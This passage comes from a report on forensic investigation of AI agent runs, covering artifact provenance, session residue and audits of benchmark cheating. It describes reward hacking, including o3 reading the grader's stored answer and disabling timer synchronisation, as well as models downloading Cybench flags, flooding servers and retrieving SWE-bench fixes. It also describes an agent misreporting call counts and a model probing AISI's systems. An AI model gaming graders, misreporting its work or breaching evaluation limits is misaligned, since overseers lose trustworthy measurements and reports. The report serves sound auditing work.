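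The researchers wrote such a program for each project from a description of what it should do and the behavioural tests, without the original at hand. These programs often had as much in common with the original as the agents' rewrites did. The study measures how well similarity scores separate rewrites from independent programs using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen rewrite scores higher than a randomly chosen independent program. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the results were 0.45 for imports and 0.40 for details. These values are imprecise because there was only one independent program per project, and a better signal may exist. But the study gives good reason to distrust any sign of copying tested only against unrelated code, because independent programs for the same task can share features, as when two face-swapping programs both import image libraries.

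The same applies to short patches for SWE-bench. The correct fix is often only a line or two in an obvious place, so two people working separately may write it identically. A match in the wording of a comment or in an arbitrary name is much better evidence of copying, because an independent author would have had many equally good alternatives.

### Copying from training data

A model can also copy without opening a file or making any other tool call. If the original was in its training data, it may have memorised some of the text or learned the design.

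Blanchard tested Claude's memory of chardet by asking it to describe the library in as much detail as it could, with no web searches or other commands. Claude explained how the old state machines classified bytes and how frequency statistics broke ties between encodings. But it got the class hierarchy wrong, left out several detectors, and invented names such as `ME_ONE` for states that have only numbers in the source. Blanchard concludes that Claude knew the design well but couldn't reliably reproduce the code. The test doesn't quite support the claim about reproducing code, because asking for a description is not the best way to get verbatim text out of a model. A stricter test would supply the beginning of an old function and ask Claude to continue it.

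OpenAI used a more persistent method in its study of SWE-bench Verified, which also produced the earlier example of GPT-5.2 reproducing a fix it had not been shown. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. It had the task description, the developers' fix and the tests, and could adapt its questions to the answers. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained. Because GPT-5's questions could give away the answer, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

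Gemini 3 Flash gave the clearest result. Given only a task's ID, it produced the fix's new pattern for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change. It could hardly have worked out the line numbers by reasoning.

The Opus 4.5 example is weaker evidence that the model had seen the solution than it first appears. The model reproduced a code comment word for word, along with the four lines of code beneath it. The fix deletes those lines, so they were already in the project, and an agent working on the task would find them in the files it was given. The match shows that Opus 4.5 had memorised part of the old source.

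Even a perfect recitation is evidence only that the model was exposed to the text, so the investigator still needs evidence that the agent used it in the run in question. The agent's reasoning sometimes provides that evidence. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter had perhaps been "added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to versions of the Django web framework. Django's developers did add it in 4.1. Without the saved reasoning, the investigator would have had only the unexplained name in the patch, which would still be a useful clue.

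Failing to extract anything from a model is weaker evidence than succeeding. OpenAI's tests also found some recall on SWE-bench Pro, but it was rarer, and no model produced a complete fix verbatim. Different questions might have revealed more, and a model may be influenced by an example it can't recite.

For chardet, this means that Claude had a good deal of information about the old design before the first session, and telling it not to use the old code couldn't remove that information. JPlag would probably have detected long passages reproduced from memory, and it found none, but it would not have detected a design reproduced from memory. Blanchard's description of the two architectures is better evidence about the design. The old versions ran many detectors in parallel, each keeping its own running confidence score, while 7.0.0 passes the text through twelve stages in sequence, using functions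 that keep no such state.

Blanchard also compared chardet 7.0.0 with encoding detectors developed for Firefox and by Google and IBM, and found that they used the same general techniques. This is the right kind of comparison because it shows what programs for the same task would have in common without copying. The control is imperfect because IBM's detector drew on the same Mozilla research paper as the original chardet, and because Blanchard made the comparison himself. Still, if Claude did borrow from memory, it probably borrowed only general ideas about detecting encodings, which the other detectors share.

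### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

In mathematics, one group can take a method from another without reusing any text. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof has been checked by computer, but that check doesn't show where the method came from.

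Live Science's article *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the two months before the announcement, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

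These statements don't entirely conflict. A researcher can hear that an approach is working without seeing any of the proof, and that information may help a lot with a hard problem. To test Buckmaster's main claim, an investigator would need OpenAI's internal messages and plans from before the run, which might show who had heard of his work and when they chose the approach. The instructions given to the agents would be just as important. If the instructions named the method or pointed towards it, the agents didn't find the method on their own, even if they found the proof.

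If the instructions contained no such hint, the trajectories would be the next thing to check. With timestamps, they could show which agent first proposed the method, what it had read by then, and whether the idea developed through failed attempts or appeared fully formed. A fully formed idea would not prove copying, because models sometimes make large jumps in reasoning and the method may have precedents in published mathematics.

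It is easier to settle whether Buckmaster's prompts could have influenced the model. OpenAI's training records should show when the model was last updated and whether the training data included any of his sessions. If the last update came before his first relevant prompt, his prompts can't have influenced the model through training. Access logs for the stored sessions would then show whether any employee or any agent in the run had opened them.

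The reconstruction also needs records from Buckmaster and Alpöge. Dated drafts, messages and version history could establish what they had worked out before OpenAI's run began. On 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, they released a heavily AI-assisted proof of breakdown with no outside force, which the mathematician Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). The proof shows that they could carry a closely related line of work to a major result, but it can't establish what they had worked out before the run.

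## Files, version history and session records left behind

Drafts, version history and saved sessions, which could help settle the Navier–Stokes dispute, are residue, meaning material left outside the trajectory. Some programs keep such records deliberately. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stores session records, the user's prompts, file snapshots, caches and logs in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. Other residue, such as half-finished files and downloaded packages, is a by-product of the work.

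### What each kind of residue can show

If a downloaded file is still on the machine, an investigator can compare it with the artifact and with known copies of possible sources. The quickest comparison uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Two files with the same hash almost certainly have the same contents, whatever their names, but different hashes don't rule out that one file came from the other. In the entity-resolution case, the agent rewrote the downloaded groups in another format, which would have changed the hash. An intermediate file from the conversion would link the two. File dates help to put such files in order, but any program with access to a file can change its date, and some download tools copy the date from the server.

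Package managers, the programs that install software libraries, often keep a copy of what they download in a cache. On a SWE-bench task, a newer version of the project in the cache may contain the developers' fix. The agent may have had an ordinary reason to install that version, so the cached copy is evidence that the agent had access to the fix, but not that it used it.

The shell, the program that runs typed commands, can save a history of them. Bash, a common shell, saves history by default only in interactive sessions, and a harness usually runs commands non-interactively, so the history may be empty even when the trajectory records many commands. Scheduler logs record when timed jobs ran, and can explain an action that no user message preceded.

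Some agents also keep memory files, which are notes for later sessions. If the session record shows that the agent loaded a note, the note can link an action to something the agent learned weeks earlier, or contradict a claim that the agent had never seen certain information.

### Version history compared with saved sessions

Version history shows a project only as it stood at each commit. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied the work done between commits on Extractor, a 21,000-line tool that recovers message formats from compiled Apple software. Claude wrote all of its code, tests and commits. The published data include 210 commits and the records of 25 sessions.

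Leith divided each function into small blocks and traced them with `git log -L`, which lists the commits that changed a given range of lines. Git can follow a renamed file, but it can't trace code when someone moves only part of a file into a new one. In that case, Leith's program searches the older code for the same text or for the enclosing function's name. When it relies on the name, it also checks that the commit changed both files. Searching by function name cut the share of untraceable blocks from 11.4% to 0.4%, although the paper elsewhere gives the remaining share as 1.9%.

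The commits don't show mistakes that Claude fixed before committing. To find these, Leith searched the sessions for a failed test run followed by an edit and then a passing run of overlapping tests. Full session records survived for 105 occasions on which Claude wrote code. On 15 of them (14.3%), the tests caught a real error, which Claude then fixed. Only four of these errors were in the program itself. Eight were in new tests, and the other three occurred when Claude made a correct change but didn't update the existing tests to match.

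An automatic search can't identify these errors reliably because Claude sometimes broke the code on purpose to check that a test would fail, which leaves the same sequence in the log. Leith therefore had a model read each episode. A person then checked the episodes the model labelled as errors and found two mistakes.

The same gap could hide copying. If an agent pasted in outside code, rewrote it and committed only the rewritten version, the source would appear in the saved session, as it did with chardet, but not in Git.

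Saved sessions can also contradict what an agent told its user. In one session, Claude said that four functions were "called millions of times". It had counted the calls 33 seconds earlier, and the highest count was 296,681.

### Investigating an OpenClaw agent

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) developed a method for examining a machine that has run OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. OpenClaw takes requests through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can run commands, control a browser and send email.

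To find out where OpenClaw leaves evidence, researchers read its source code and then installed it on a virtual machine running Debian Linux. They carried out one action at a time, copied the whole disk after each, and compared consecutive copies to see which files the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They filtered out the operating system's background activity and checked the remaining files against the inputs they had given. Most of the evidence was in a single hidden folder, `.openclaw`. Investigators rarely have a copy of the disk from before an incident, but they can still use the resulting catalogue of files.

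The investigator begins with agent characterisation, which means establishing which model the agent used and what it could do. OpenClaw keeps old copies of its configuration, each with the date of its last change, so the investigator can estimate which settings applied at a given time. The list of available tools is harder to recover. It sometimes appears in the logs, but without a session number, so the investigator has to match it to a session by time.

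Knowledge reconstruction means working out what information the agent had. OpenClaw doesn't save the complete context it sends to the model, so the investigator has to approximate it from memory files and the session record. If the agent read or edited a memory file, the record may contain the file's earlier text, but it won't contain edits the user made directly. The record also marks where OpenClaw replaced older conversation with a summary, after which the model may no longer have had the details.

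In interaction tracing, the investigator works out what the user asked for and what the user could see. Telegram messages arrive with the sender's name, account number and time. The saved session can hold more than the user saw, because with some models OpenClaw forwards only the final answer, without the reasoning and tool calls. The user may therefore not have known that the agent took a particular step.

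Action reconstruction puts the agent's actions in order. Each tool call in the session record has an ID, which also appears with its result. For shell commands, the record may include how long the command took and whether it succeeded. OpenClaw's separate runtime logs use the same IDs, so a call that appears in those logs but not in the session record suggests that someone has altered the session file.

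The final phase is attribution. The investigator traces each important action back through the session to a user message, a memory entry, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier reasoning, and then puts it in one of four classes:

- **Instructed:** the user directly asked for the action.
- **Interpreted:** the agent derived it from an ambiguous request.
- **Self-initiated:** the agent began it without a request.
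- **Indeterminate:** the evidence does not settle the origin.

Assigning these classes requires judgement. If a user asks OpenClaw to tidy a folder and it deletes some old drafts, one investigator might call the deletion interpreted and another self-initiated. Scheduled jobs are also easy to misclassify. Gruber and Hilgert treat a scheduled action with no preceding user message as a sign of autonomy, but the user may have asked for the job weeks earlier, so the investigator should also look for the session that created the job.

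Gruber and Hilgert used the disk alone to recover messages, tool calls and their results, memory files, old settings, and whatever reasoning the model's provider had returned. They examined one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system. They did not examine main memory, network traffic or companion devices, or test how long the evidence lasts. Other agents may leave much less. An earlier study of Microsoft's AutoGen framework, which Gruber and Hilgert summarise, recovered no structured record of tool calls.

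### Turning a log into a dependency graph

A session record lists calls in the order they happened, but a call may use a file from twenty steps earlier rather than the output just before it. A dependency graph links each call to the later calls that used what it produced.

The basic method is to look for part of one call's output in the input of a later call. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, link two calls when a web address, file path, file name, identifier or hash appears in exactly one tool output and then again in a later call. If it appeared in several outputs, its source would be ambiguous. They treat the link as evidence that a value reappeared, not as proof that the later call depended on the earlier one.

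Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, build their graphs with a similar rule. Suppose call j produced an item e, and K(e) is the set of names, paths and other strings that identify it. The program links e to call i if

K(e) ∩ refs(i) ≠ ∅ and j < i,

where refs(i) is the set of references in call i's input. In other words, the later call has to mention the item by at least one of its identifiers.

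This rule works well for files but misses information the agent read and then paraphrased. AgentTrails also looks for weaker signs, such as shared search terms or table columns, and stores them as candidate links. A language model can propose changes to the graph, and the program rejects any that refer to missing items or run backwards in time. The exact matches, the candidates and the model's changes remain distinguishable, so a reader can check the basis for each link.

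Wu and colleagues demonstrated the system on a physics problem from SciAgentGym, a benchmark of scientific tool use. The graph showed several constants feeding into one intermediate quantity, which two later calculations used. They also compared three runs of a gene-analysis task by an agent called Discovera and found that the lower-scoring runs made extra calls off the main path. These examples show that the graphs can be useful, but they don't measure the graphs' accuracy. The researchers have marked 234 correct links by hand in 10 trajectories, but so far they report only that early results are promising.

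In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of this research, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest labelling each link by whether the software running the agent recorded it directly, a person or model inferred it afterwards, or the agent declared it. They consider the agent's declarations the weakest.

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace for reviewing long research runs that relies partly on such declarations. Its tree has the research goal at the root and branches for the directions that the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Each step links to the papers, hypotheses and experiments it produced. The tree depends on prompts that require the agent to write down its decisions and the alternatives. In some phases the prompts require two or three postponed options, so the agent may have added some options only to satisfy the prompt.

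Suh and colleagues tested Atlas with 14 researchers, who each reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. The 28 runs produced an average of 170 artifacts each. On a seven-point scale, participants' median rating of how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, although the same decisions were available in both. The study measured how well participants thought they understood the decisions and did not test whether they found more errors.

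Six of them then used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had thought, based on the agent's chat summary, that an experiment had run successfully, but learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. This is only one case, but it is closer than the ratings to what an investigator needs.

### A worked example

The following example is invented. An agent has to calculate the average temperature at ten weather stations from a supplied file, `readings.csv`, and submit the averages as `result.csv`. The instructions name both files. The agent makes five tool calls:

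1. It lists the task folder, and the output includes `readings.csv`.
2. It downloads a table of published averages and saves it as `ref.csv`.
3. It displays the first lines of `ref.csv`, which contain three stations' averages and a note that 99.9 means a missing reading.
4. It runs a short program that averages the values in `readings.csv`, skips every 99.9, and writes `result.csv`.
5. It compares `result.csv` with `ref.csv` and finds that all ten averages agree.

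The agent then submits `result.csv`. Suppose the investigator has the session record, all three files and their hashes after each call, and has no reason to doubt any of them.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `ref.csv` to calls 3 and 5 | Both commands name the file, and their outputs match its contents | Proved |
| `readings.csv` through call 4 to `result.csv` | Running the same program on the same readings gives a file with the submitted file's hash | Proved |
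| Call 1 to call 4 | The name `readings.csv` appears in both, but also in the instructions | Inferred |
| Call 3 to call 4 | The value 99.9 appears in both, but the model may have known this code for missing data already | Inferred |
| Call 5 to the decision to submit | The agent submitted the file just after the comparison | Inferred |

A program that looks for exact matches would link call 1 to call 4, because the file name appears in only one tool output. The agent could still have taken the name from the instructions.

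The graph proves that the program calculated the submitted averages from the supplied readings, but the agent might have written a different program without the download, since the note about 99.9 was in its context when it wrote the code. If call 4 had copied the averages from `ref.csv`, the same kinds of evidence would have proved that. If the task banned looking up published averages, the agent broke that rule whatever the program did.

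### Missing records and misleading replays

Real investigators seldom have hashes after every call. When OpenClaw starts its logger, it deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old. Deleted sessions last longer, because the program only renames the session file and removes it from an index. Leith lost some of the Extractor sessions because Claude Code deletes session records after 30 days by default. Lost records also hampered the investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

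Routine clean-up deletes many files, and when a run ends, its container may disappear with everything the harness didn't copy out, so a missing file is not in itself a sign of concealment. Surviving files may also have changed since the run, which can be hard to detect unless the system keeps logs designed to reveal alterations.

A record that looks complete can omit changes. Claude Code can save snapshots of files so that a user can undo its edits, but according to Anthropic's documentation, these snapshots cover changes made with its editing tools and generally not those made by shell commands. If an agent edits a file with the editor and then alters it with a shell command, the last snapshot may not match the file on disk. A background program that the agent started in one call may also keep writing files during later calls, so an investigator who relies on file dates could attribute those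 changes to the wrong call.

Claude Code's snapshots also leave out edits by sub-agents. OpenClaw gives each sub-agent a separate session, in which the parent agent's instructions appear as messages from a user. An investigator who reads only that session could conclude that a person had asked for the work. The parent's session contains the call that started the sub-agent, and identifiers link the two sessions. OpenClaw also keeps a short list of sub-agent runs, but by default it removes entries after about an hour.

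Giving the agent the same task again may not fill these gaps. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw behaved differently across runs even when they fixed everything they could control. When asked for a reminder, it could create a scheduled job or edit its file of periodic tasks. They give three reasons: the model chooses its output partly at random, the context changes as memory and other files change, and outside services may respond differently. Configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same across their runs, but the agent's reasoning, tool choices and memory notes varied.

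A replay that produces the same artifact therefore shows one way the artifact could have been made, but not that the original run made it that way. In the weather example, rerunning the saved program proves where the averages came from, because the program does the same thing every time. Rerunning the agent without `ref.csv` might show that it can still skip 99.9, but not what led it to do so in the original run.

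## Audits of benchmark runs

Benchmark harnesses usually save the trajectory, so people who run benchmarks seldom have to reconstruct a run from leftover files. They can review hundreds or thousands of old runs and count how often agents took a shortcut. Published cheating rates on Cybench, the hacking benchmark on which CAISI caught GPT-5 downloading a walkthrough, range from 0.3% to 37.1%. Much of that range comes from how the auditors set up the runs and what they counted.

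### METR's search through o3's runs

In June 2025, METR reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, METR's general suite of tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

One task asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The grader calculated the correct answer first, to compare with the program's output. o3's program searched the grader's running code for that answer and returned it. The program also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so it appeared to take almost no time.

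METR looked for hacks on RE-Bench by reading the trajectories with implausibly high scores. It found hacks in three groups of tasks, then read every o3 run in those groups. This turned up many more cases, because failed hacks don't produce high scores. HCAST scores are capped at 1, so a successful hack scores no higher than an honest success. METR therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet flag suspicious HCAST runs, then reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

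METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, or because the tasks were harder. The closer reading of the RE-Bench runs may also explain part of the difference. METR tried both detection methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model and found five hacks in total. The detection model caught four and the search for high scores caught three, so METR warns that its counts may be well below the true number.

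Some cases were hard to classify. In a programming-contest task, the agent often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, but there were no stored answers. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it's unclear whether trying to read answers that don't exist is cheating.

Newer models have made the 0.7% figure out of date. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects other examples. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. The company Cursor judged that in 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro, the model had retrieved the solution.

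### CAISI's audit of its old logs

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI audited far too many logs to read by hand. It gave each trajectory to three reviewer models, along with the run's score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples. Each reviewer reported any cheating it found, with a reason, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI kept the detections whose average confidence was at least 5, and people checked every reported case of successful cheating.

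The reviewers needed the intended solution because hacking puzzles hide their flags in many places. Without it, they often mistook a legitimate discovery for a shortcut.

CAISI divides the cases into two types. In solution contamination, the agent gets information it was not supposed to have. In grader gaming, the agent submits something that satisfies the grader without doing the task. An investigator looks for contamination mainly in what the agent read, and for gaming mainly in what it built or did to the target.

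| Benchmark | Type | Successful cases | Share of all logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Contamination: flags or walkthroughs found online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Contamination: newer versions of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Gaming: disabled checks or special handling of test cases | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Gaming: effect caused without the intended vulnerability | Several models | 4.8% |

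Hamin and Edelman present these shares as lower bounds. The shares also pool all the models, which hides differences between them. CAISI names five models on SWE-bench Verified, each with one run per task, so o4-mini's five cases are 0.2% of all the runs but 1% of its own.

CVE-Bench has the highest rate. In its tasks, an agent must exploit a particular known vulnerability and cause some effect on a server, such as making it stop responding, but the grader checks only for the effect. In one run, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formed request that would trap the server in an infinite loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding.

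Several models found loopholes in the same few CVE-Bench tasks, so the 4.8% reflects faults in those tasks as much as the models' willingness to cheat. CAISI also had not told the agent that it must use the named vulnerability.

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model guessed a flag on at least one Cybench task, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On CVE-Bench, some models edited their own copy of the target's source code to remove its protections, which did nothing to the server they were supposed to attack. These counts are less certain than those in the table because CAISI reports human checks only for the successful cases.

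Anthropic found a similar imbalance on BrowseComp, a test of web research. In two runs, Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark, then found and decoded the answers. According to Rogero, it tried and failed to do this in another 16 runs.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the agency now runs coding evaluations entirely offline and limits internet use in hacking evaluations to installing software and visiting approved sites. The agency also rewrote its instructions, which had never told agents that they couldn't look up Cybench flags online. The clearer rules also led the audit's reviewers to raise fewer false alarms.

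### When the harness supplies the answer

In the METR and CAISI cases, the model took the shortcut. Stein, Brown and colleagues reported in *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (2026) that some of the answers on Terminal-Bench 2.0 came from the harness instead. They used Meerkat, a tool that searches many trajectories for violations.

An entry on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard combines a model with a harness, and the company that submits the entry may have built the harness itself. A notice from Terminal-Bench describes three agents that received answers or tests in this way:

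- **OB-1**, from OpenBlock, had encrypted solutions stored inside its program. Terminal-Bench removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.
- **Pilot**, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's tests as part of its set-up. QuantFlow said it had done this by accident when it adapted its internal testing code. Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.
- **ForgeCode** begins each run by writing a file called `AGENTS.md`, which holds guidance for the agent. In several runs, it downloaded the solution and put it in this file. Terminal-Bench changed the scores for those runs to zero.

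In a case like OB-1's, the model may have done nothing wrong and simply followed the material it received, as it would in an honest run. A judge that looks only for misconduct by the model could therefore clear the run. An investigator also has to check what was in the agent's files and context before the model's first action, and read the harness code that put it there. In Pilot's case, the set-up code shows that the model had access to the tests, but only the trajectories can show whether it opened and used them.

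Terminal-Bench calls it cheating when the submitter changes the benchmark or provides task-specific information, and reward hacking when the model exploits a loophole. The notice lists ForgeCode as a case of cheating, but ForgeCode received the penalty for reward hacking. That label fits if the model itself decided to search for the solution while preparing its notes. If the model was following ForgeCode's software or instructions, it was cheating, because the company supplied the answer.

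Terminal-Bench's new rules require submitters to provide a trajectory for every passing run, and an agent judges each trajectory. A run with reward hacking scores zero, and if the submitter cheated, the whole entry is removed. Submitters can challenge a finding, and the maintainers promised to publish the judge so that companies could check their runs before submitting.

This is a large improvement on accepting scores alone, but the trajectories still come from the company under audit. A company that hides solutions in its harness could also leave them out of the record. Publishing the judge makes its decisions easier to check, but a dishonest submitter could test tricks against the judge to find ones it misses.

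### Dreadnode's study of 22 models

The 37.1% figure for Cybench comes from Dreadnode, a company that sells security tools. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models from seven developers on the benchmark's 23 medium-difficulty tasks. The agents had a shell, Python, and tools for searching and reading the web. Each model attempted every task once under each of three prompts:

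- **Baseline:** the prompt did not mention cheating.
- **Standard:** it told the agent to solve the task legitimately, and not to search for the solution or read the flag from the surrounding system.
- **Severe:** it said that the run was monitored, listed the forbidden actions, and warned that any of them meant automatic failure.

This produced 1,518 runs. The researchers audited all of them but excluded 23 from the results because Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without doing anything under the standard prompt.

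Claude Sonnet 4.6 first judged each trajectory for cheating. The researchers had noticed that it overlooked cheating in trajectories of more than 100 messages, so they added a program that searched for text suggesting cheating, such as a web search naming the competition or a command to find flag files. Sonnet 4.6 reconsidered the cases where it and the program disagreed, and a person decided any that remained unresolved. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 22 models under test and had the second-lowest cheating rate overall. That may be a coincidence, and the program and human reviewer gave some protection against a lenient judge, but a judge from outside the study would have been better.

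| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Runs with any cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes with cheating | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| Clean passes, as a share of runs | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

At baseline, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, didn't pass a single task. Of the 167 baseline runs with cheating, 161 involved the web. On one task, Opus 4.8 recognised the competition, downloaded its official solutions, and found the flag written out in one of the files. On another, Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a server's access rules before it searched for a write-up. The write-up showed that adding a second slash to the address would bypass the rules, but Sonnet 4.6 still had to build the rest of the attack.

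The stricter prompts clearly reduced cheating. By contrast, in METR's 2025 test on one RE-Bench task, o3 planned to reward hack in 80% of 20 attempts, and adding "Please do not cheat" did not change the rate. The models and tasks are too different to say whether newer models follow such instructions better.

Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that strict prompts push some agents from web searches towards probing the system they run on, for example by looking for flag files. Web cheating fell from 161 runs under the baseline prompt to 25 under the severe one, while probing rose from 15 runs to 20. An increase of five runs across 22 models could easily be chance. The severe prompt also named some of the off-limits files, so a few agents may have learned from it where to look.

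### How much the cheating raised scores

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between the baseline pass rate of 41.5% and the clean pass rate of 26.1% to cheating, and say that cheating inflated some scores by up to five times. Their own results suggest a smaller effect. An agent that cheated on a task might have passed it anyway.

The fivefold figure is for GPT-5.4, which passed 10 tasks at baseline, 2 of them cleanly, and 11 under the standard prompt, 9 of them cleanly. Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20. The researchers estimate that chance can change a model's total by about four tasks, and both increases in clean passes are larger than that. Both models could evidently solve many of the tasks for which they had looked up answers. Across all models, the severe prompt reduced the pass rate, including cheated passes, only from 41.5% to 36.6%.

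Passes depended on cheating much more on some tasks than on others. On three cryptography puzzles, partial-tenacity, robust-cbc and failproof, agents recorded 37 passes across the three prompts and only one was clean, so most of those passes probably depended on cheating. By contrast, no model passed frog-waf cleanly at baseline, but five did under the severe prompt.

Dreadnode has a commercial interest in persuading people that security evaluations need closer scrutiny, and the researchers ran the study on software the company sells. But they are fairly open about their method, publishing the prompts, much of the judge's instructions and the results for each model. The paper is also more careful than the company's publicity. On Dreadnode's website, Kouremetis (2026) says an anti-cheating prompt had "backfire effects" on four models, making them cheat more, whereas the paper treats these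 small increases as noise.

Four of the seven developers publish cybersecurity evaluations, and Kouremetis and colleagues found no mention of an audit for cheating in any of them. Anthropic had described Cybench as "saturated" after Opus 4.6 passed nearly every task. In Dreadnode's runs, Opus 4.6 passed 20 of 23 tasks at baseline, five of them with cheating. Under the severe prompt, it passed 18, one of them with cheating. Its high score seems to have been mostly genuine, but readers could not have determined that from Anthropic's report.

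### Why the Cybench rates differ

Stein and colleagues give the middle estimate for Cybench, 3.4%. The published rates use different denominators, and Dreadnode's counts can yield more than one rate.

| Audit | Cases counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Runs solved by cheating | All logs | 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues | 16 runs solved using public write-ups or overwritten tests | 464 successful runs | 3.4% |
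| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | 78 passes with any cheating | 210 passes | 37.1% |
| The same 78 passes | 78 passes with any cheating | 506 runs | 15.4% |

Dividing by all runs instead of passes lowers Dreadnode's figure to 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's, so the denominator explains only a small part of the difference.

Differences in internet access probably explain more. CAISI's agents could reach the internet through the shell and Python. Dreadnode gave its agents a search engine and tools for reading web pages, and nearly all the baseline cheating went through the web. Nobody has measured the effect of removing only the search tools.

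Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that earlier evaluations found less cheating partly because their prompts already discouraged it. This can't explain CAISI's result, since CAISI acknowledges that its Cybench instructions didn't forbid looking up flags. It could apply to the runs that Stein and colleagues examined. With the severe prompt, Dreadnode's rate falls to 5.9% of passes, fairly close to the 3.4% that Stein and colleagues found.

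The auditors also defined cheating differently. Dreadnode counts a search for a write-up as cheating even if it returns nothing, so if an agent searches, finds no help and then solves the puzzle honestly, its pass still counts as cheated. CAISI's 0.3% includes only runs in which the shortcut led to the solution. But Dreadnode is more lenient about guessing. CAISI lists flag guesses among the failed attempts to cheat, while Dreadnode instructed its judge to ignore them.

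The models and tasks differed too. CAISI's logs included many older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only o3 and GPT-5 successfully used online solutions. Dreadnode tested mostly 2026 models. Neither Dreadnode nor AISI found that more capable models generally cheat more, so any effect of the newer models may come from how developers trained them rather than from their capability.

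CAISI used all 40 Cybench tasks, while Dreadnode chose 23 that were neither trivial nor too hard. Even among those 23, five tasks with no clean passes at baseline accounted for 40 of the 78 cheated passes. An impossible task can provoke more extreme behaviour. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task so that nobody could solve it, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

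How thoroughly each audit searched could also change the rates considerably. CAISI discarded detections below its confidence threshold, while Dreadnode designed its text search to catch as many cases as possible and then removed false alarms. CAISI may therefore have missed cases that Dreadnode's method would have found, but finding out how many would require a second audit of the same logs.

Even a single model's cheating rate depends heavily on the conditions. AISI found that all five models in its own hacking evaluations tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a 14.1% rate for GPT-5.4. On Dreadnode's tasks, the same model cheated in 56.5% of runs at baseline, 30.4% under the standard prompt and 8.7% under the severe prompt.

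## Re-running the task with the shortcut closed

Finding out whether an agent needed the answer it looked up requires re-running the same task without access to that answer. Dreadnode's stricter prompts asked agents not to look but left them with web access, so they could ignore the request.

An agent can take a shortcut in every run without needing it in most of them. Suppose an agent looks up the fix whenever it can, and passes a task in 90% of runs when the fix is available and 80% when it isn't. It needs the fix for only about one in nine of its passes. Another agent might also pass 90% of runs with the fix available, but none without it. The two agents' trajectories could look the same in runs where the shortcut is open.

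### Cursor's test of Opus 4.8

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes a comparison that the coding company Cursor published in June 2026. An auditor model read 731 SWE-bench Pro trajectories from Anthropic's Opus 4.8, run at its maximum effort setting. The auditor was given the problem statement and the trajectory, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. In 57% of all trajectories, the agent found the merged fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history.

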